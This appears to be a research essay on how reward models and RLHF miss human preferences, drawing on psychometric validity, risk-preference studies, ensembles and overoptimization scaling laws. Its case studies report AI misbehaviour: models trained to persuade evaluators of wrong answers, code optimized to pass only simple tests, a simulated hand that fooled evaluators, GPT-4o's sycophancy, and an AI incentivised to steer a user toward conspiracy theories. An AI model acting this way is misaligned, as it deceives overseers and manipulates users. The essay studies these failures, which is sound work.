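Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest people could update the proxy as the world changes. They define a feature's sensitivity as roughly how much true utility changes for each unit of resources spent on that feature. Including the most sensitive features in the proxy guarantees an improvement if the AI takes small steps and doesn't waste resources.

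But sensitivity depends on the weights. At (3, 3), the more sensitive feature is thoroughness if w is above 0.5 and encouragement if w is below 0.5. If w varies between 0.3 and 0.7 depending on the question, the developer can't tell which feature to include.

They also suggest holding every omitted feature constant, which doesn't require a settled weight. If the chatbot has to keep encouragement at 3, it stops at (3.58, 3), which is better than the starting state for every w above zero. Neth objects that developers often use a proxy because they can't measure the omitted features, and so can't easily hold those features constant either.

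Neth thinks it more realistic to stop when things seem to be getting worse. This requires knowing only whether true utility is rising or falling, but that can also depend on the elicitation procedure. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the angles between the proxy, the true reward and the boundary of what is feasible to explain when the fall begins. The same geometry applies here. Once the chatbot reaches the resource limit, true utility falls immediately if w is below 0.6 but keeps rising for a while if w is above 0.6. An annotator whose weight changes with the question could therefore say "stop" when she rates answers separately and "carry on" when she compares them.

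### What the conditions take for granted

Neth's results cover where optimization ends up but not how quickly it gets there. With a weight of 0.7, the learner is better off than at the start until encouragement falls to about 0.1. A developer who stops optimizing well before then may never harm her.

The theorem about omitted features also assumes that every feature uses up resources. If a chatbot can add a kind sentence without making its advice less thorough, a proxy for thoroughness gives it no reason to leave the sentence out. Something other than the optimization, such as a rule that every answer must be polite, could also keep a feature above its minimum.

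When preferences are unsettled, the main assumption is that the omitted features matter enough under every ordering we are prepared to count. The model takes true utility as given, so nothing in it supports this assumption. If one way of asking leads annotators to put a weight of 0.9 on thoroughness, Actual Balance fails for that weight. Unless the developer has a reason to discard those answers, they can't say that the proxy has made things worse than at the start.

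## Agreement between methods as evidence of a preference

When elicitation procedures agree, a developer doesn't have to choose between them. Suppose an annotator picks the dense piano plan (A) over the curt answer (D) when she compares them, rates A higher when she sees each alone, and would pay more for it. A week later she goes back to A, and she explains that D told her nothing she could use. It is natural to conclude that she prefers A to D, and that a reward model could miss this preference. Any one of these methods might mislead, but it would be a coincidence if they all misled in the same direction. The argument's strength depends on whether that would be a coincidence.

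### Convergent and discriminant validity

Psychologists have long used this kind of argument to decide whether tests of personality and intelligence measure anything. Campbell and Fiske (1959) gave it a standard form in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. They point out that every test score reflects both the trait and the method used to measure it. A child's score for honesty, for example, may reflect both how honest she is and how generous her rater is. To separate the two, a researcher has to measure at least two traits by at least two methods and correlate every measure with every other.

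One of their examples comes from a 1934 study of schoolchildren, which used classmates' ratings and a word-association test. These are the correlations for two of the traits, with each measure's reliability (roughly, how well it agrees with itself) on the diagonal:

| | Courtesy, classmates | Honesty, classmates | Courtesy, word test | Honesty, word test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courtesy, classmates | 0.82 | | | |
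| Honesty, classmates | 0.74 | 0.80 | | |
| Courtesy, word test | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.28 | |
| Honesty, word test | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.38 |

Measures have convergent validity if different methods agree about the same trait. They have discriminant validity if measures of different traits don't agree too closely. Campbell and Fiske ask for four things:

- Two methods of measuring courtesy should correlate substantially. Here the correlation is only 0.13.
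- They should correlate more than measures that share neither trait nor method. But the word test for courtesy correlates slightly more with classmates' ratings of honesty (0.14).
- They should correlate more than measures of different traits by the same method. But classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlate at 0.74.
- The traits should be related in the same pattern whichever method one uses.

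The rest of the table suggests that classmates gave high marks for everything to the children they liked, so the 0.74 may not mean that courteous children tend to be honest.

Campbell and Fiske treat reliability and validity as two ends of a scale. Reliability is agreement between methods that are as similar as possible, and validity is agreement between methods that are as different as possible. The developer can test reliability by having the annotator repeat the same comparison three days later. Comparing her ratings with her later use of the plan is a better test of validity.

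Discriminant validity matters for preferences too. Suppose an annotator appears to like thorough answers under every method, but also appears to like long ones, even when the extra text only repeats what came before. The agreement between methods may then reflect a preference for length rather than thoroughness.

### Risk preference

Researchers have applied this test to people's appetite for risk more thoroughly than to almost any other preference. They measure it in three main ways: by asking people how willing they are to take risks, by asking how often they smoke, gamble and so on, and by having them choose between risky and safe options, usually for money.

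Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, gave 39 such measures to 1,507 adults in Basel and Berlin, and repeated them with 109 people six months later. The average correlations were:

| | Stated attitudes | Reported habits | Choice tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| With other stated attitudes | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| With other reported habits | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
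| With other choice tasks | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| With the same measure six months later | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.46 |

The researchers also looked for a general factor, a single score that would account for what the measures have in common. They found one, which they call R, and it was very stable, correlating at 0.85 over six months. R accounts for about 19% of the variation in all 39 measures (61% of the 31% that their model explained), but for little or none of the variation in the choice tasks.

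*The risk elicitation puzzle* (Pedroni, Frey and colleagues, 2017) looked more closely at six of the choice tasks. In a game where people pumped up a balloon for points and lost them if it burst, nobody took more risk than would maximize average winnings, but in a card game 79% did. Only 13% of people stayed on the same side of that level of risk in all six tasks, compared with 9% when the researchers shuffled the results among people. People's rankings relative to one another weren't much more consistent, with correlations between tasks ranging from 0.06 to 0.34.

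Pedroni and colleagues suggest that people may construct risk preferences when asked, while Frey and colleagues conclude that people have a stable trait. Both papers use data from the same 1,507 people. Their conclusions differ mainly because Pedroni and colleagues analyse only choice tasks, whereas Frey and colleagues also include self-reports.

Later work has mostly confirmed the gap between methods. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, pooled data from 579,114 respondents on 358 measures of risk appetite and found an average correlation between measures of 0.17. Measures of stated attitudes correlated with one another at 0.41, measures of habits at 0.21 and choice tasks at 0.20, but correlations between the three kinds of measure were around 0.1 or lower. Choice tasks were also much less reliable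 (0.25) than measures of stated attitudes (0.61) or habits (0.60).

By Campbell and Fiske's standards, this is poor evidence for one risk preference that every method reveals. It is better evidence for a stable attitude that people report when asked about themselves. Frey and colleagues defend such reports by noting that R also appears in habits like smoking. But those habits are self-reported too, so some of that agreement could come from the shared method.

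### Stable answers under methods that disagree

People can give steady answers under each method even when the methods disagree. Suppose, for example, that 10% of the variance in people's scores on a task comes from a general taste for risk, 60% from something stable but peculiar to the task (such as a liking for balloon games), and 30% from noise.

When people repeat the same task, both sets of scores reflect their general taste and whatever is peculiar to that task, so the scores correlate at 0.7. Scores from two different tasks of the same kind share only the general taste, and they correlate at 0.1. Each task therefore appears to measure something well, but mostly not what the other tasks measure.

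Noise lowers correlations both between methods and within them. The usual correction divides the correlation between two measures by the geometric mean of their reliabilities. In this example it gives 0.1 / √(0.7 × 0.7), or about 0.14, which is the general taste's share of the stable variance. When Frey and colleagues applied the correction, the correlations rose but the gap between choice tasks and the other measures remained. Bagaïni and colleagues found that differences in reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in how well measures agreed.

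The part of a measurement that is peculiar to one method might reflect a preference rather than an error, if the preference depends on the frame but stays the same within it. For example, an annotator might always keep a dense plan when asked what to keep, and always delete it when asked what to delete. The peculiar part might also reflect a skill, such as working out the odds in a card game.

These correlations compare people, but a developer usually wants to compare answers. If every annotator prefers A to D under every method, there are no differences between annotators to correlate, even though the methods agree perfectly. To compare answers, the developer should count how often the methods agree on which of two answers an annotator prefers.

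### How much agreement is worth

Suppose the developer asks an annotator about A and B by three methods, such as choosing, rating and pricing. If she has a stable preference, each method returns it 85% of the time, and the methods go wrong independently. All three then agree with probability:

0.85³ + 0.15³ = 0.614 + 0.003 ≈ 0.62

If she has no preference and makes up each answer separately, with even odds, all three methods agree with probability 2 × 0.5³ = 0.25. Agreement is therefore about 2.5 times as likely if she has a preference as if she doesn't. A developer who sees the methods agree should multiply the prior odds of a preference by this likelihood ratio, so even odds become about 2.5 to 1, or a probability of about 71%.

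Now suppose that she has no preference but all three methods lead her to pick the longer answer. Agreement is certain, and the likelihood ratio falls to 0.62. It also matters how likely the developer thinks such a cue is:

| If she has no preference | Chance that all three agree | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a preference, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| She makes up each answer separately | 0.25 | 2.5 | 71% |
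| Length decides all three half the time | 0.63 | 1.0 | 50% |
| Length always decides all three | 1.00 | 0.6 | 38% |

In the last row, agreement makes a preference less likely, because imperfect methods sometimes disagree about a real preference but always agree when the same cue determines every answer. Adding methods lowers the ratio further in that case. With five methods, it falls to 0.44 if length determines every answer, but rises to about 7 if she makes up each answer separately.

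Agreement is more informative when the methods are biased in different directions. For example, with two methods, someone without a preference might favour the dense plan (A) over the encouraging answer (B) 80% of the time when comparing them but 20% of the time when rating them separately. The methods would then agree 32% of the time (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8). If both methods instead led that person to favour A 80% of the time, the methods would agree 68% of the time. For someone with a preference, they would agree about 75% of the time, assuming for simplicity that each method still matches the preference 85% of the time. The likelihood ratio for agreement is therefore about 2.3 when the biases are opposed and 1.1 when they are the same.

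A developer who can't find an unbiased method may still learn a lot from two methods with opposite biases. If an annotator favours A in a side-by-side comparison and also in separate ratings, where its density puts people off, the side-by-side format isn't the only reason she favours it.

As with repeated questions, agreement can't tell a preference she already had from one she works out the same way each time.

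### Memory and methods that measure different things

People may also agree with themselves because they remember what they said. In the anchoring experiments, people kept later prices in line with a more or less arbitrary first answer. Suppose the annotator repeats her first answer from memory 60% of the time on each of the other two methods, and answers afresh otherwise. If she has no preference, each later answer matches the first 80% of the time, so all three match 64% of the time (0.8²). If she has a preference, all three match about 82% of the time, which lowers the likelihood ratio from 2.5 to 1.3.

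Frey and colleagues gave everyone the measures in the same order, with similar ones next to each other, so they consider whether earlier answers influenced later ones. They argue that the choice tasks were also next to each other but hardly correlated, and that carry-over within a session couldn't explain why people gave similar answers six months later. The first point is weaker than the second, because it is easy to give matching answers to two questions about one's attitude to risk, but hard to know how many pumps of a balloon would match a decision in a card game.

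A developer can reduce the effect of memory by leaving several weeks between methods, or remove it by using different annotators for each method. But using different annotators shows only whether the methods agree on average, so it can't establish that any individual has a preference.

Disagreement is also hard to interpret. If all three methods measure the same thing with 85% accuracy, someone with a stable preference will give conflicting answers 38% of the time, compared with 75% for someone who makes up each answer. A conflict therefore cuts the odds that the person has a stable preference roughly in half. If the methods measure different things, as they may, a conflict is even weaker evidence against a stable preference.

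Bagaïni and colleagues suggest several ways this could happen with risk. How often someone drives dangerously depends on whether she owns a car, and how often she drinks may depend on addiction. Choice tasks may partly test how well people handle numbers. Olschewski, Rieskamp and Hertwig (2023) found in *The link between cognitive abilities and risk preference depends on measurement* that people with better numeracy or working memory reported slightly more tolerance for risk. Choice tasks showed no such link on average, and the results varied widely from task to task.

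A learner might prefer the dense plan but never open it because she has no time to practise. Her behaviour then conflicts with the choice she made when comparing plans, but this doesn't cast doubt on her preference. The developer needs some reason to think both methods would have revealed a preference before counting a conflict between them as evidence against it.

### Ensembles of reward models

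Developers sometimes train several reward models, called an ensemble, and combine their scores, hoping that at least one model will give a bad answer a low score. If the models all score A above B, this is not necessarily further evidence that people prefer A, because the models may agree only because they share training data or a base model.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested how much a reward model depends on its base model. They trained five language models from scratch, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the sample of text. For each task, they then trained five reward models from each base model. All 25 did about equally well on data like their training data. But when the researchers used one reward model to pick the best of several new answers, reward models with the same base model scored that answer higher than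 those with a different one.

Ensembles of reward models built on different base models worked better than ensembles built on the same one, but their members still shared some mistakes. In the human preference data for a chatbot, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists. After the researchers optimized chatbots against the reward models, the share of lists rose to roughly half for three of the five members and for the ensemble as a whole. The list format had become a shared cue, like length in the calculation above.

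More recent work puts numbers on shared errors among language models that developers prompt to act as judges, which are not the same as trained reward models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared such judges' verdicts with reference labels. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the effective number of independent judges is:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

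For ten judges built from five open-weight models, the correlation ρ was 0.21, so together they provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. By this formula, the effective number of judges cannot exceed 1/ρ, so a thousand judges with the same correlation would still count as fewer than five independent ones.

More accurate judges shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, all from different companies, averaged 92% accuracy on 400 pairs from the benchmark RewardBench, but their errors correlated at 0.56, making the three equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Adding weaker open-weight judges to a group of six leading models doubled the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. Despite being more independent, the mixed group reached the right majority verdict less often than the three leading judges did (91.5% against 93.3%).

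An "error" here is a disagreement with the reference label, so wrong labels could account for some of the correlation. Suppose the labels are wrong for 4% of pairs, and each judge independently misjudges 4% of pairs. Each judge then disagrees with about 8% of the labels, as the leading judges did, and the judges' apparent errors correlate at about 0.46 even though their real errors are independent. Hossain and colleagues found that reversing up to 10% of the labels barely changed the correlation among their ten open-weight judges. But those judges were wrong over a third of the time, so wrong labels would account for a smaller share of their apparent errors.

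Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that one can't detect an error shared by every member of an ensemble from the scores alone. Suppose every member gives a list 3 points. The list may be worth 3, or it may be worth 1 and every member may overrate it by 2. The scores are the same either way, so disagreement between members reveals only the errors they don't share. Detecting a shared error requires an outside measure of quality, but any noise in that measure looks just like an error shared by every member. Afrin and Shihab therefore propose using two outside measures whose errors are unrelated to each other and to those of the ensemble.

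The obvious outside check on a reward model is fresh human judgement, but collecting it means choosing an elicitation procedure again. If every model in an ensemble was trained on side-by-side comparisons, their agreement is evidence only about what people choose side by side, however many models there are. People might answer differently if asked another way.

To test whether the methods agree because of a shared preference for longer answers, a developer could train one reward model on comparisons, another on separate ratings and a third on which plans learners return to, each from a different base model. The developer could then look at pairs in which the more thorough answer is also the shorter one. If all three models still score the thorough answer higher, and people still favour it under each procedure, a shared preference for length can't explain the agreement.

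## Reward-model failures sorted by what they missed

Developers can also go back to people after a failure and show them what the optimized system produced. If people reject it, and still reject it when asked in other ways, that helps show what the reward model missed.

### Two questions about each failure

Suppose a reward model gave an output a high score and somebody later called it a failure. We can then ask:

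1. Would the people who supplied the judgements reject the output under the same elicitation procedure?
2. Would they reject it once they knew the relevant facts, and go on rejecting it when the wording, the order and the day changed?

The answers sort failures as follows:

| Same procedure | Once informed, asked in several ways | What the reward model missed |
|---|---|---|
| They reject it | They always reject it | A stable preference, which the original procedure also brings out |
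| They reject it | It depends how one asks | Their answers under that procedure, which they may have constructed |
| They approve it | They always reject it | A stable preference that the original procedure failed to bring out |
| They approve it | It depends how one asks | Nothing under that procedure, though it conflicts with others |

The remedy depends on the row. If people reject the output under the original procedure, collecting more judgements of the same kind should help. If they approve it but would reject it once informed, more of the same judgements would reinforce the error, so the developer has to show or tell people something new. In the last row, the developer has to decide which way of asking should count.

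A stable preference isn't necessarily latent, because a person could work out the same rejection anew each time. The sorting of most cases is also provisional, because researchers have rarely asked the same people both questions.

### Summaries that got worse

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used RLHF to train a language model to summarize Reddit posts. For the feedback, labelers chose the better of two summaries.

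To see how far they could push this, the researchers optimized several language models to different degrees against an early version of the reward model. Labelers then compared the models' summaries with ones written by the posts' authors. Light optimization improved the summaries. With further optimization, labelers liked them much less than the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences.

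This is a clear same-procedure miss, because people rejected the summaries in the same kind of comparison that supplied the training data. Whether they would have rejected them under other procedures is less certain. Labelers were comparing summaries of a given post, so they had a source to judge them against. They also agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, compared with 73% agreement among the researchers themselves, which suggests that the labelers' standards weren't unusual, although the researchers had trained the labelers to agree with them.

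### A reward model in place of people

Measuring this rise and fall precisely would take a very large number of human judgements. For *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They then trained smaller reward models (3 million to 3 billion parameters) on these labels and optimized language models against those smaller reward models.

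The gold score rose at first and later fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the optimized model's answers have moved from the original model's. When the researchers picked the best of n answers, the gold score followed this formula, where 0 is the original model's average:

gold score = d(α − βd)

Here α measures the early gains, and β measures how quickly errors overtake them. Under this formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The researchers chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning they replaced βd with β log d, so the score returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak.

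Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Above that number, more comparisons raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization.

The gold model assigns a fixed score to every answer, whether or not anyone asks for it. The experiment therefore builds in something like a latent preference and shows how a proxy can miss it, but it can't show that people have one. The gold model also reads the same text as the proxy. If it overrates flattery, flattery counts as a real improvement in this experiment. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that labels may not match what people intend, and that their setup doesn't capture the overoptimization this causes.

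*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines how much optimization a given set of preference data can support. That is the right question for a same-procedure miss, but more data from the same procedure won't reveal what people would have said under a different one.

### The hand in front of the ball

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained AI agents on people's choices between short clips of behaviour, asking about less than 1% of what the agents did. This method trained the simulated hand that seemed to hold a ball but had only moved between the ball and the camera.

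The evaluators approved of the trick only because they couldn't see that the hand had missed the ball, so rewording the question wouldn't have helped. A reward model that scored the trick highly had predicted their approval correctly.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture so that people could judge depth. Because changing the procedure fixed the problem, it counts as a cross-procedure miss of a stable preference.

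### Length and lists

Reward models often favour long answers. People sometimes do too, so a long answer isn't necessarily a failure.

Stiennon and colleagues had labelers make small edits to improve summaries, then checked whether other people preferred the edited versions. People preferred them 84.1% of the time, and the largest reward model tested did 82.8% of the time. But when the edit shortened the summary, people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time and the reward model only 62.6%. The reward model therefore gave length more weight than people did.

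Some of this bias may come from the training process. In the experiment on reversed labels, Wu also measured the correlation between a reward model's scores and the length of the answers. It was 0.16 with the original labels and 0.39 after random reversals had made the labels worthless. Random labels don't favour long answers, so annotators can't be the source of the second figure.

It is harder to say how long people want an answer to be. Stiennon and colleagues describe the trade-off between a summary's length and its coverage as partly arbitrary. When they controlled for length, the share of comparisons in which labelers preferred their best model's summaries to the human-written reference summaries fell by about five points, to roughly 65%. A reader might value the extra detail when comparing two summaries side by side, but prefer the shorter one when she is in a hurry. If so, a reward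 model that scores the longer summary higher conflicts with only some of her judgements.

Padding is different because a reader who notices that an answer repeats every paragraph gains nothing from the repetition, however their preferences are elicited. Gao and colleagues report seeing optimized models give very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

Developers can also skip the reward model and train a chatbot directly on comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds overoptimization there too. Correcting for length did not cure it and may have made it worse, so length can't have been the only thing that went wrong. (The standard in this study was GPT-4's choices, so it is only indirect evidence about people.)

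Lists are a less certain case. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment on ensembles, optimization made lists far more common, although they had been equally rare among the preferred and rejected answers. If annotators had liked lists in general, we would expect more of them among the preferred answers, so a reward model that favours lists this strongly probably mispredicts the annotators. A developer could check by showing annotators the same content as a list and as prose.

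### Wrong answers that persuade

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether optimization makes answers better or only more convincing. In one task, a language model read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes each to decide which answer was right. Few people could have read a passage properly in that time, since the average length was about 5,000 tokens, or several thousand words. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct.

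The researchers trained the question-answering model with two rewards, one based on earlier judgements of the same kind of argument and the other on people's choices on Chatbot Arena. For programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because they had found that people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate before | After |
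|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, earlier judgements | +6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The answers and programs were hardly more likely to be correct after training. On questions the model got wrong both before and after, evaluators' approval of its wrong answers rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with the first reward and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the second.

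The evaluators approved of these answers, but we have good reason to think they would reject them once informed. The researchers had asked them which answer was correct and paid them more for getting it right. Someone who picks a wrong answer under those conditions has made a mistake about the passage rather than constructed a preference for being wrong.

This case is less clear-cut than the simulated hand, however. The judgements behind the rewards came from people other than the study's evaluators, working under different procedures. Visitors to Chatbot Arena compare two answers to their own questions, and the people who supplied the earlier judgements had no time limit. There were also few evaluators, the language models had only 7 billion parameters, and the researchers reweighted some results because they had changed which questions they used. The study is good evidence that this can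 happen, but it doesn't show how often it happens in current chatbots.

Evaluators' errors rose most with the reward based on training judgements made without a time limit, so removing the limit wasn't enough to prevent the problem.

### Flattery and the GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT and withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

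Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check, and that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

Before the update's release, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company went ahead because of the positive signals from users. It completed the release on 25 April and began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

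The answer to the first question therefore seems to be no. OpenAI's user trials can draw on button clicks, side-by-side comparisons and patterns of use, so the approval may not have depended on a single response format.

The second question is hard to answer from OpenAI's account. The expert testers were not the users who had liked the model, so the disagreement between them could be a difference between people. OpenAI also says its written standards discourage flattery, but these describe what the company wants. The account has no figures on whether users who approved of the model later changed their minds.

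The answer may also differ from one part of the behaviour to another. Suppose a man asks a chatbot about quitting his job tomorrow, and it calls the plan brave. He clicks thumbs-up, then finds that he can't pay his rent. He would probably reject the reply however the developer asked him about it. Another user might enjoy the chatbot's warm tone, learn that it is warm to everybody, and still enjoy it. A third might like the tone in a single reply but find it tiresome after ten in a row.

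The forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's first statement, in which the company blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. OpenAI could test this explanation by asking the same users for feedback again some weeks later, and by showing them the same advice in a plainer tone.

### When the answer supplies the frame

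In studies of constructed preferences, experimenters usually choose the frame. When an annotator judges a chatbot's answer, much of the frame is part of the answer, including its wording, how confident it sounds and what it mentions first. Optimizing the answers can therefore change the frame as well as the content.

Suppose the dense piano plan (A) and the encouraging answer (B) each come in two versions. Both versions contain the same sentences, but one starts with the effort involved and the other with the benefits. An annotator says whether she would recommend the answer, and her chance of saying yes is:

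| | Effort first | Benefits first |
|---|---|---|
| Dense plan (A) | 55% | 80% |
| Encouraging answer (B) | 50% | 85% |

A is ahead when both start with the effort, and B is ahead when both start with the benefits. Each averages 67.5% across the two orders, so she has no overall preference between the contents. But putting the benefits first adds 30 points on average.

Now suppose the chatbot writes A and B equally often and starts with the benefits in only 5% of its drafts. Just 2.5% of its drafts are then B with the benefits first. A reward model that predicts the annotator perfectly gives that version the highest score, and picks it whenever it is available:

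| Drafts to choose from | Chance of ending up with B, benefits first |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% |
| 16 | 33% |
| 64 | 80% |
| 256 | 99.8% |

B has won because an order that was rare before optimization is now almost universal. The reward model hasn't made a same-procedure miss, since the annotator does approve of this version most often. A developer who looked only at the result might conclude that people prefer encouragement to thoroughness.

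Optimization can do much less of this when preferences are settled. Suppose the annotator would recommend the curt, vague answer (D) 10% of the time with the effort first and 15% with the benefits first. Putting the benefits first still helps D, but neither version comes close to A or B. When people construct their preferences, the choice of frame can decide which content wins.

Random variation in frames tends to average out over many judgements, but optimization favours whichever frame raises the score most. Picking the highest-scoring draft is enough to produce this effect, even if the chatbot represents nothing about the annotator's psychology.

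*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) treats a person's preferences as a state that changes as she uses a system. The paper separates the actions the system learns from what it calls the interaction structure, which covers how the system presents information, frames options and asks for input. Designers and institutions set this structure.

That division suits a recommender system, where designers lay out the page and the system picks the videos. It is harder to apply to a chatbot, whose answers contain both the advice and much of its presentation. To control the presentation, a developer could rewrite every answer in a standard order before annotators see it. This would stop optimization from selecting the order but wouldn't make the comparison neutral, because A wins under one standard order and B under the other. The developer could instead show each answer's content in both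 orders and train on the average, which in this example would give A and B equal scores.

Kanwal and Tran also propose limits on how a system may influence people. One is that it shouldn't increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape their preferences. That would rule out the persuasive wrong answers in Wen and colleagues' study, but not the choice of order in the piano example, where the annotator reads the same true sentences either way. Another is that people should still endorse the outcome in hindsight, and the man who left his job would not endorse his.

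### When use changes the user

Asking people again later is a good test only if the system hasn't changed their preferences in the meantime. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) shows why a system might have an incentive to change them.

In their example, an AI can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. The first exposure gets a reward of −100, because Bob doesn't want it. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then values each further exposure at 100. If the AI maximizes the sum of his reactions as they occur, three exposures are worth −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. Over any period longer than two steps, its best policy is to keep exposing him.

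Judging everything by Bob's original preferences would remove this incentive. But if he was already a conspiracy theorist when the developer measured his preferences, the AI would keep giving him conspiracy theories and might stop him from changing his mind. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which preferences should count, and find that each either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical.

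Kanwal and Tran discuss a cautious rule that accepts a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing under every set of preferences the person might have. Doing nothing always passes this test, so an AI that followed it might rarely do anything else. Bernheim and Rangel's unambiguous choice has a similar weakness, since each added frame can leave more options unranked.

Bob is a made-up example, but the same thing could affect the test for flattery. Someone who has used a flattering chatbot for six months may have come to expect praise, and so approve of it under every procedure. To check for this, the developer could randomly give some users a plainer chatbot and compare the two groups' judgements at the end. Kanwal and Tran's limit on influence relies on a similar comparison. It restricts how far and how fast a person's preferences may diverge from where they would have gone under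 a baseline, such as minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor. They leave open how to measure that distance and how much of it to allow.

### The cases compared

| Case | Kind of miss | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Over-optimized summaries | Same-procedure, probably of a stable preference | High that people rejected them; moderate that the preference is stable |
| Proxies for a gold reward model | Same-procedure, against a standard fixed in advance | High, but it isn't evidence about people's preferences |
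| Hand in front of the ball | Cross-procedure, of a stable preference | High, because a clearer view exposes the mistake |
| Too much weight on length in summaries | Same-procedure | High for the reward model tested |
| Long or short answers of similar quality | Cross-procedure at most, of a preference that people may construct | Low, without repeated judgements in different formats |
| Lists | Probably same-procedure | Low to moderate, because lists suit some questions |
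| Persuasive wrong answers | Cross-procedure, of a stable preference for correct answers | Moderate, because the study was small and the procedures differed |
| GPT-4o's harmful encouragement | Probably cross-procedure, of a stable preference | Low to moderate, without follow-up of the same users |
| GPT-4o's flattering tone | Possibly cross-procedure, of a preference that people may construct | Low, for the same reason |
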